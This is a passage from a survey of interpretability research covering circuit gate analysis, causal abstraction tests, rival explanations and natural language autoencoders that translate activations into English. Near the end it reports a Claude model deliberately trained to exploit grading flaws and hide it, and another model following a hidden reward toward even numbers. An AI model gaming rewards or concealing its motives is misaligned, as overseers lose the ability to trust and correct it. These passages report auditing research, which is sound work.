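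In other cases, a NOT is present but hidden. For example, a component might respond to "grass AND NOT snow", with only grass in the clean photograph and only snow in the corrupted one. Corrupting either input turns the component off, and if both are corrupted, restoring only one doesn't turn it back on. The method would report an ordinary AND gate with two inputs. This is correct if "true" means "as in the clean photograph", but the reader wouldn't learn that the component depends on the absence of snow.

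Even a real backup often only approximates an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components made up for about 70% of what the removed component had contributed, whereas a true OR gate would make up for all of it.

### Sums that look like gates

AND and OR gates contributed about equally to the output, and ADDER gates contributed far more. This is unsurprising in a transformer, where each component adds its output to the residual stream. Heimersheim and Nanda say that most effects in such experiments are additive when measured by the scores the model gives to possible answers. But the same sum can look like an AND or an OR with a different measure.

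Suppose two heads each add 2 to the lead of the right answer over the wrong one, and the model gives the right answer whenever that lead is positive:

| lead without the heads | lead with one head | lead with both heads | heads needed for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 1 | both (AND) |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | either (OR) |

The heads do the same thing in both rows, but a researcher who only checks whether the answer is right would report different gates. Measuring probabilities causes a milder version of this problem, since adding 2 to a score may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Chen and colleagues used a measure based on probabilities, so some of their AND and OR gates could be sums of the heads' contributions to the score.

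The proportions of the gate types also depend on the search program. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EAP found far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning found few AND or OR connections. EdgePruning favours connections with large individual effects. Chen and colleagues say it finds few AND connections because an AND gate's effect is divided among its inputs.

Many ADDER connections are also miscounted as AND if the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, because they then appear only in the larger one. Chen and colleagues reduced these errors by keeping the two circuits the same size, but this is still the researcher's choice. A statement like "a third of this circuit consists of AND gates" means little without the search method and the cut-off.

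A sum with many possible values also doesn't fit into a Boolean formula. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Navigating by Old Maps*, which tracked circuits in two larger models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, during further training. To count conflicts between the circuits for two tasks with a SAT solver, they had to turn the circuits into formulas, so they rewrote ADDER gates as OR in one circuit and as AND in the other. This may be good enough for finding conflicts, but the resulting formulas no longer describe how the model combines its components. They also found that the circuits moved to different components during training, even for a task on which the model was already more than 85% accurate. A description of the gates may therefore hold for only one version of a model.

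For additive connections, "these three heads each raise the score for 'Mary'" is more accurate than a description that joins the heads with a logical "and" or "or". Readers can also infer from it that removing one head will weaken the answer without necessarily changing it.

### Small circuits in weight-sparse models

Circuits would be easier to describe if each component had only a few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then pruned the model, searching for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average activation. At the same level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times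 smaller than those in ordinary models.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It works in two steps:

1. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

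This is a clear account in words, but "AND" and "OR" would add little to it. The same is true of a circuit that determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. The circuit marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough.

Because of the averaging step, the model should mistake a very long nested list for a flat one, since the brackets make up a smaller share of the text and the average falls. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the full model, before pruning, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment caused the opposite error. These tests are better evidence for the account than the size of the circuit, because they show that the account predicts mistakes on new inputs.

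Gao and colleagues also tried to force every activation in their circuits to take one of only two values, as a gate would require. This often worked, but the results varied a lot. The bracket signal, for example, needs at least three values to distinguish text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list.

### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

Gao and colleagues found that their circuits could do the tasks alone, and that removing them from the full model severely damaged its performance. But they said the circuits did not meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that the explanation treats as equivalent.

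In a later replication with small models trained on simple stories, the weight-sparse models again usually had smaller circuits that looked easy to understand. But some of these circuits did not work the way the full model did.

In one test, the pruning program had to find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one opening with a woman's name. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The model had never learned this task, so pruning can evidently build a new computation by choosing which parts of a network to switch off. It is somewhat reassuring that the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed fewer nodes, about 10.

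Pruning also changed how the remaining parts worked. In the full model, one attention head focused on the name in the sentence. Pruning removed the nodes that direct this attention, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still gave the right answer because its remaining nodes responded strongly only to names. A description of the pruned circuit would therefore omit the step in which the full model finds the name. In another circuit, a node that responded to men's names in the full model responded to women's names after pruning.

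The most telling test used sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should match the first person's gender. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman. Two rules fit all of them:

- Use the gender of the first name.
- Use the opposite of the gender of the second name.

These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it must have been using something close to the first rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced circuits that did well enough on the original examples, but many of these circuits got almost all the same-gender sentences wrong because they had implemented the second rule. A perfectly accurate description of one of these circuits could therefore be wrong about the model.

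The replication mostly set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which may give larger but more faithful circuits. The replication's results are therefore stronger evidence against the pruning method than against weight-sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some support for the training method, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best models.

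### Turning a circuit into English automatically

In these studies, people wrote the descriptions. Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time to explain each circuit. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) tried to automate the writing of descriptions for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small.

The method first restores each attention head's clean activation on a corrupted prompt and measures how much of "Mary"'s lead over "John" returns. This is denoising, so it can miss heads that only work together. The six highest-scoring heads accounted for 61.4% of the lead in total. A language model then received the names of the heads, how strongly they attended to each name, and GPT-2's confidence, and wrote a one- or two-sentence explanation. In one example, it wrote that GPT-2 predicts "Mary" because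 head L9H9 gives Mary 66.5% of its attention and John only 7.0%.

Mahale tested the cited heads on 50 prompts. Sufficiency measures whether their contributions add up to the full lead. Comprehensiveness measures how much of the lead disappears when the heads are ablated. The F1 score combines the two.

| heads cited | sufficiency | comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the six found by denoising | 100% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
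| chosen by their attention patterns | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| six random heads | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

Ablating all six cited heads left "Mary" with 78% of its lead on average. Mahale attributes this to backup mechanisms, which is plausible given the OR gates that Chen and colleagues found in the same model. But ablating six random heads reduced the lead slightly more, and their F1 score was almost the same. These measures give little evidence that the explanations cite the heads that matter most. The sufficiency score is also hard to interpret. It was exactly 100% on every prompt, although the same heads accounted for only 61.4% of the lead by the first measure, so the score may have reached a ceiling.

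Mahale also reports that the language model's sentences scored 99% for quality, compared with 60% for sentences made from a fixed template. The score is based on whether a sentence includes five things: the names of heads, attention percentages, the predicted word and the names of the two people. The template had no place for percentages or the second person's name, so it could not score above 60%. Adding blanks for these two items would probably have closed the gap. The score doesn't measure whether the word "because" is justified, and nobody tested whether the sentences helped readers.

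On 34% of the prompts, ablating the cited heads removed less than 15% of the lead. Mahale describes three reasons for such failures:

- The work was spread over many heads, so no short list could cover it.
- An important head for that prompt was missing from the fixed list of six. Head L10H10 was among the top contributors in 82% of the failures.
- Some heads were active but added nothing that other heads didn't already provide.

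Adding L10H10 to the list lowered the F1 score from 36.0% to 34.4%. The model's confidence was almost uncorrelated with comprehensiveness (0.009), so a reader who sees a confident answer and a precise sentence about L9H9 can't tell whether the answer depended on that head. A more faithful sentence would have to mention that the model would probably still answer "Mary" without the head.

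## How is a logical account of a network tested, and can rival accounts pass?

Researchers test a logical account by changing something inside the network and checking whether the result matches the account's prediction. For example, if a network computes C as A AND B, replacing the value of A should change C in a specific way. An account that passes many such tests is more credible, but a different account may pass the same ones.

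### From Austin to Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised that "Austin" tends to follow such a sentence.

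To find out, they built a substitute model that replaced the neurons with a transcoder with 30 million features, and traced which features influenced which others. The result suggested two steps, in which features for Dallas first activate features for Texas, and these then combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

They then tested this account on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

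This is good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin should not have answered "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit them.

The test doesn't show that the account is complete. Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut alongside the two-step path, so "Texas AND capital" describes only part of how the model gets to "Austin". They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

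The account is also uncertain because its features belong to the substitute. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a substitute can match the original's outputs while computing them differently. However, the swap changed the real model's answer. A substitute that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear, so the test is partly independent of the substitute. Lindsey and colleagues warn that an indirect chain of features in the substitute may not exist in Claude. They give the most weight to changes in the model's answer because their way of intervening guarantees some of the agreement between features in the earlier layers.

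### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Formal tests extend the Dallas experiment to every variable in an account. Researchers write the account as an algorithm and add a mapping from activations to values of the algorithm's variables. For example, a mapping might set P to true whenever a certain neuron's activation exceeds 0.5.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call a mapping consistent if running a step of the network and then translating the activations always gives the same result as translating first and then running the matching step of the algorithm.

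An interchange intervention makes the same kind of swap as the earlier example with Italy and France, but in both the network and the algorithm. Researchers run the network on one input (the base) and replace the activation that stands for P with its value from another input (the source). They also run the algorithm on the base, with P set to its value on the source, and compare the two outputs.

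Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the outputs match. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the algorithm is an exact causal abstraction of the network if IIA is 100%, meaning it is a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way. Below 100%, the abstraction is approximate.

Take an XOR network with an OR neuron and an AND neuron, whose output is 1 if the OR neuron is on and the AND neuron is off. Suppose one researcher correctly reads the OR neuron as "a OR b". Another believes that the network computes (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), and reads the same neuron as "a AND NOT b". Both accounts predict the right output for every normal input. They differ when the base is a = 0, b = 0 and the OR neuron's activation comes from another input:

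| source (a, b) | network's output after the swap | predicted from "a OR b" | predicted from "a AND NOT b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Over all 16 pairs of base and source, the first account has an IIA of 100% and the second has 62.5%.

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA only measures whether the normal outputs agree, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes. The choice of pairs therefore matters. With four possible inputs, researchers can try every pair, but with a language model they have to sample them. According to *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), the theory doesn't specify which interventions to test.

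Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a test that randomly replaces activations with others that an account treats as interchangeable, then checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same. For example, if a neuron only computes "a OR b", using its activation on (0, 1) in place of its activation on (1, 1) should not change the model's behaviour. A vague account passes easily because it allows few replacements, and an account that treats no two activations as interchangeable always passes because it allows none.

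### A transformer that solves logic puzzles

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that IIA doesn't directly check whether an account's intermediate steps match the network's. The paper develops a stricter set of checks and applies it to a small transformer that solves 2-SAT puzzles.

Solving a 2-SAT puzzle means deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. The formula consists of clauses that must all be true, and each clause joins two variables with OR. Either variable may be negated. For example, "(x OR y) AND (y OR NOT z)" is satisfiable, because it is true when x is true and y and z are false. Palumbo and colleagues used formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. Their transformer, which has two blocks of attention and neurons, classified 99.76% of new formulas correctly.

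They concluded that it works by brute force:

1. The first block reads the formula and stores each clause at the position of its second variable.
2. Neurons in the second block check whether particular assignments of true and false satisfy the formula. Five variables have 32 possible assignments.
3. The output is "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active, which is close to an OR.

Only 34 of the second block's 512 neurons mattered for the answer, and all of them pushed it towards "satisfiable". Many responded to several assignments rather than just one. Palumbo and colleagues described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description uses only OR, so that a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. But sometimes an assignment that satisfies the formula makes a neuron less active, so they also fitted decision trees, which can represent any Boolean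 formula.

Their checks, which they call axioms, use two translations, one from activations to the account's symbols and one back again. The four axioms are:

- **Prefix equivalence:** the account, run from the start up to a given step, reaches the same intermediate result as the network.
- **Component equivalence:** a single step of the account gives the network's next result when it starts from the network's previous one.
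- **Prefix replaceability:** the network's answer stays the same if the account takes over all the steps up to a given point.
- **Component replaceability:** the answer stays the same if the account takes over one step.

The checks on whole prefixes are necessary because small errors in single steps can add up. These were the error rates, given as upper limits with 95% confidence:

| part of the account | intermediate result differs | final answer changes after replacement |
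|---|---|---|
| first block, list of clauses | less than 0.01% | 4.2% |
| 34 neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| 34 neurons, OR only | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The OR-only description is worse than the decision trees at predicting which neurons are active but better at preserving the model's answers, so which one a researcher would prefer depends on which of these they check. The 18.2% also makes the predictions look worse than they are, because a single wrong prediction among the 34 neurons counts as an error.

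The scores depend on how the researchers translate between symbols and activations. They counted a neuron as "true" if its activation exceeded 0.5, but set the activation to 2 when they wrote "true" back into the network. Without this amplification, up to 25% of the answers changed with the decision trees and up to 14% with the OR-only description. The account treats weakly and strongly active neurons as the same, but they affect the rest of the network differently.

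The scores also depend on what counts as the same result. If the account had to list the two variables of each clause in the right order, the first block's error would rise from almost zero to 85%. Ignoring the order is reasonable here, because "x OR y" means the same as "y OR x" and the order has little effect on the second block. The choice was harder for a second model, which adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Its published account matched perfectly when Palumbo and colleagues treated intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they rounded one step's values to one decimal place, that step never matched.

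Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary but possibly not sufficient. They compared two descriptions of the neurons, so it is unknown how many others would have passed.

### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough that they could search through the possible explanations. Their main example computes XOR perfectly and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They searched in two ways, which correspond to the two usual strategies in circuit research.

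In the first search, they began with the circuit. They tried every way of removing neurons and connections and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR by themselves. For each circuit, they went layer by layer, listing every gate that each neuron could represent, given the gates before it and the possible cut-offs between true and false. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

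In the second search, they began with two algorithms that compute XOR from simpler gates and tried to assign the gates to groups of neurons. They found 159 mappings with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

A circuit from another network of the same size shows how one neuron can have two readings. The circuit had 24 in all. Its first neuron is most active when both inputs are off and least active when both are on, so its gate depends on the cut-off:

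| a | b | activation | true if above −0.003 | true if above 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | above 0.321 | true | true |
| 0 | 1 | in between | true | false |
| 1 | 0 | in between | true | false |
| 1 | 1 | below −0.003 | false | false |

The neuron computes NOT (a AND b) with the lower cut-off and NOT (a OR b) with the higher one. A second neuron in the same layer behaves the same way. XOR is true when NOT (a AND b) is true and NOT (a OR b) is false, so the network needs both gates, but either neuron can be either gate. The two neurons have one assignment of gates in 12 of the 24 readings and the reverse assignment in the other 12.

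Only some of these readings are serious rivals. "The activation falls as more inputs are on" is true of both neurons and covers both gates, so the disagreement arises partly from reducing a three-level signal to true or false. Some of the algorithms are also closely related. In the same network, four of 56 possible formulas for XOR had perfect mappings, and two of these four are the same formula rewritten with De Morgan's laws. But other explanations disagree about which neurons perform the computation, and rewording can't reconcile them. The count leaves out readings in which several neurons together represent one gate.

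### What changes the number of explanations?

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. The circuit figures are too low because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to keep the search manageable. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

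Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had to use its neurons more efficiently. The number kept falling up to four gates, then did not change significantly. This is some reason to hope that large models, which learn many tasks, have fewer rival explanations than their size would suggest.

Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but each circuit had more readings, so the average total rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Untrained networks that computed a gate by chance also had several explanations, so training doesn't create the problem.

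They then tried a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, so they examined only its last layers, which are as small as those of the XOR networks. They found 3,209 circuits that worked on the training images. Each can be combined with the intact earlier layers to form a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits. The problem therefore persists with real images, but because the search covered only a very small part of the network, we can infer little about how the number of circuits changes with scale.

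### Testing circuits on unusual inputs

XOR has only four inputs, which may be why many circuits get all of them right. More varied inputs might show which circuits behave like the full network. In the weight-sparse language models, for example, sentences with two names of the same gender exposed circuits that followed the wrong rule.

A 2026 follow-up tried this on XOR networks with two hidden layers of two neurons. Several circuits again scored perfectly on the four standard inputs, and choosing the smallest didn't leave a single circuit, because some had the same number of connections. The follow-up then compared circuits with the full network on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the normal range, such as 0 and 10 in place of 0 and 1. It also compared their raw output scores, which can differ even when they round to the same answer.

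For a network trained with noise, the two best circuits remained too similar to tell apart. For a network trained without noise, one circuit matched the network better on noisy inputs and another matched it better on inputs outside the range. Some circuits computed XOR more reliably than the full network did when the inputs were noisy. This counts against them as explanations, because they don't reproduce the network's mistakes.

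Training without noise does not constrain how a network behaves on inputs other than the four standard ones, so its circuits can differ widely on those inputs. Testing unusual inputs can rule out some circuits, but a researcher still has to decide which inputs the explanation should cover.

### Rival accounts in language models

Language models are too large for a complete search, but researchers can search within a chosen group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for two-step questions like the one about Dallas. In one example, a model has to get from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from a question that asks only for the first step, where the right answer is "France". The intermediate answer then scored higher than the final one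 in 28 of 32 cases across three small models. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had one to eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it. The claim that a subset carries the intermediate step could therefore be true of either one, and neither would be the only place where the step happens.

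Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had only a small lead, but in 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the cutoff between small and large leads was chosen after some of the data had been examined. The alternatives also come from comparing scores, and Yavuz didn't check them by having the models write out their answers.

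An earlier experiment by Yavuz shows how an account can pass several tests and still be wrong. In a model that chose between two capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The effect also carried over to reworded and new questions. These results fit the account that the neurons store knowledge about capitals, but the neurons instead supplied a constant signal that the model needed and that didn't contain the answer. Their activations were nearly the same for every capital question, so replacing them with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing.

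Replacing activations can also disrupt a model without transferring any information. In the two-step questions, inserting activations from an unrelated question also greatly reduced the right answer's lead. The Dallas experiment is more convincing on this point because it is hard to see how disruption alone could make a model answer "Sacramento".

Evidence is mixed on whether rival whole circuits are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If circuits are interchangeable, a general description of what they do might be correct even if the list of components is arbitrary. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable, so two equally careful researchers could reach different conclusions about what the model does.

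The circuit researchers find can also change when they replace their examples with others that have the same meaning. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a search with guarantees against such changes. This would make results easier to reproduce, but a search could reliably return one circuit and still miss another that works equally well.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that having several valid explanations is not a problem if each is useful. For example, physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions, so nobody has to choose between them.

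This is a good answer for someone who only wants to predict or control a model within the tested range. An engineer who can change "Austin" to "Sacramento" doesn't need to know whether other features could have done the same. But the answer is weaker for an auditor who wants to remove a dangerous ability, because disabling one group of neurons may leave a backup in place.

Another reply is that toy networks may be misleading, because a network with six hidden neurons that learns one gate is very different from a transformer trained on vast amounts of text. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. Yavuz's results suggest that some of the problem remains, though alternatives seem rarer when a model is confident.

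Choosing the simplest explanation didn't single out one explanation in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, who also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They see more promise in stricter causal criteria. Full causal abstraction has to account for all the states of the network, whereas IIA tests only the parts that the mapping uses. Researchers should show that any component an explanation leaves out has no relevant effect.

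Gauderis and colleagues combine simplicity with a stricter standard of faithfulness. They require the description of each component to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that component does, within a chosen margin of error, which excludes empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function". They prefer the shortest explanation that meets this standard. Which explanation is shortest still depends on the language used, since "falls as more inputs are on" is short in English but has no direct equivalent in a formula made of gates. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that complexity depends on the interpreter, and propose measuring the structure of the model instead.

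### Mappings that do the work themselves

Stricter causal tests also need a limit on the mapping between the algorithm and the network. Many studies use a linear mapping, in which a variable in the algorithm corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, it can match any network perfectly to any algorithm for the same task.

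One of these assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations, so the activations contain enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently powerful mapping can compute from them the value the algorithm's variable should have, even if the network never computes that value. A perfect score then reflects what the mapping can do.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with Pythia models on the task with Mary and John. With a flexible mapping, they reached an IIA of 100% for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The smallest trained models also failed the task but could be matched to the algorithm for it.

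As training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the mapping seems to reflect something about what a model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Linear mappings avoid the trivial matches, but they may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. They also don't guarantee a unique explanation, since Méloux and colleagues found their many rival explanations with simple cut-offs on small groups of neurons.

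### When criteria for faithfulness disagree

The best explanation in a set can change with the criterion used to judge it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows this for explanations that list which parts of an input mattered for a single output. The paper doesn't cover circuits, but the 2-SAT neurons raised a similar problem, because which description was better depended on the check.

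In one example, a model gives a score of 20 when four features are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each assign an importance to every feature, and the two features with the highest values count as that explanation's reasons.

| importance of features 1 to 4 | features named | error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | loss if only the named features remain (lower is better) | loss if the named features are removed (higher is better) |
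|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one criterion. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but features 1 and 2 are nearly useless without the others. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone lowers the score only a little, while removing both lowers it by 19, so each partly compensates for the loss of the other.

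Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these criteria is the single correct measure of faithfulness. "Features 3 and 4 mattered" could mean that the score depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and these claims need different tests. A researcher should therefore decide what the explanation claims, and what people will use it for, before choosing a criterion.

They apply this to credit decisions. Lenders in the United States must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history AND high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One method, proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, divides the joint effect equally, so the first two factors get 2 each. A letter with two reasons would name the late payments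 and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but would miss an OR, just as removing connections one at a time does in a circuit. If a short history OR high credit use is enough for the full penalty, correcting only one would not reduce the penalty for an applicant with both, so the letter would list neither.

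## Can a second model translate internal states into English?

Feature labels and circuits describe a model part by part. To learn what a model represents at one moment, a researcher has to look up the labels of all the active features and work out how they fit together. Some researchers instead pass the whole list of activations to a second language model, which writes a description in English. Anyone can read the description, but the second model can write fluent sentences about things the activations don't contain.

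### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes the oracle as a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains the question and a placeholder, and the researcher adds the studied model's activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholder's position. Training uses questions with known answers, such as what hidden instruction the studied model's prompt contained or which words came just before the position the activations were taken from.

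The wording of a question can bias an oracle's answer. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle might answer "yes" based on the question alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained some oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10%. When asked about a model's answer on electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up story about memorable brand names. The oracles' simple training recipe probably made both problems worse.

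### From activations to text and back

In the same paper, published in May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The **verbalizer** receives the activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
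- The **reconstructor** reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activations.

Each autoencoder reads one layer at one token position at a time. Training reduces the reconstruction error:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original list of activations, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The expression ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between them. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average list of activations, h̄:

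FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

The two parts learn together. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors, while ordinary training moves the reconstructor's output closer to the original activations.

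Nothing in the loss requires the descriptions to be true, or even to be English. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a code that no person can read, and in some early runs the text did become garbled while the FVE rose. Two parts of the training procedure work against this:

- **A warm-up.** Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.
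- **A penalty.** During the main training, the verbalizer loses reward if its next-token probabilities move far from those it had after the warm-up. This keeps its writing close to ordinary English.

After the main training, the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on the exact wording. During the warm-up, the verbalizer learns to describe a model's thinking from another model's guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

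### Rabbits, rewards and Russian replies

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The descriptions already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the second line began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether Opus was using this information:

1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
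2. The reconstructor turned the original and the edited description into activations.
3. They took the difference between the two results, rescaled it, and added it to Opus's activations at the line break.

When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing Opus's activations outright with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme. The same replacement did work in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning.

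Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment partly addresses this. The prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of a single token, and used the difference as before. Odd answers became more common, and the effect was larger than with a random direction. It's hard to explain this by a particular word becoming more likely, because the edit changed only whether even numbers were described as rewarded or penalized. But Opus's behaviour in this setting depends on small details of the prompt, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

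The descriptions also helped solve a practical problem with early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. However, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such conversations, each with a different reply language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model began to use it.

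Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. These examples are strong evidence of the fault, even if some sentences in the descriptions were wrong.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, reports a test on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in how models are graded and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor with access to the autoencoder found the underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts, without seeing the training data responsible. It succeeded in less than 3% of attempts with other tools. Explanations from autoencoders for a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

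### How often are the descriptions wrong?

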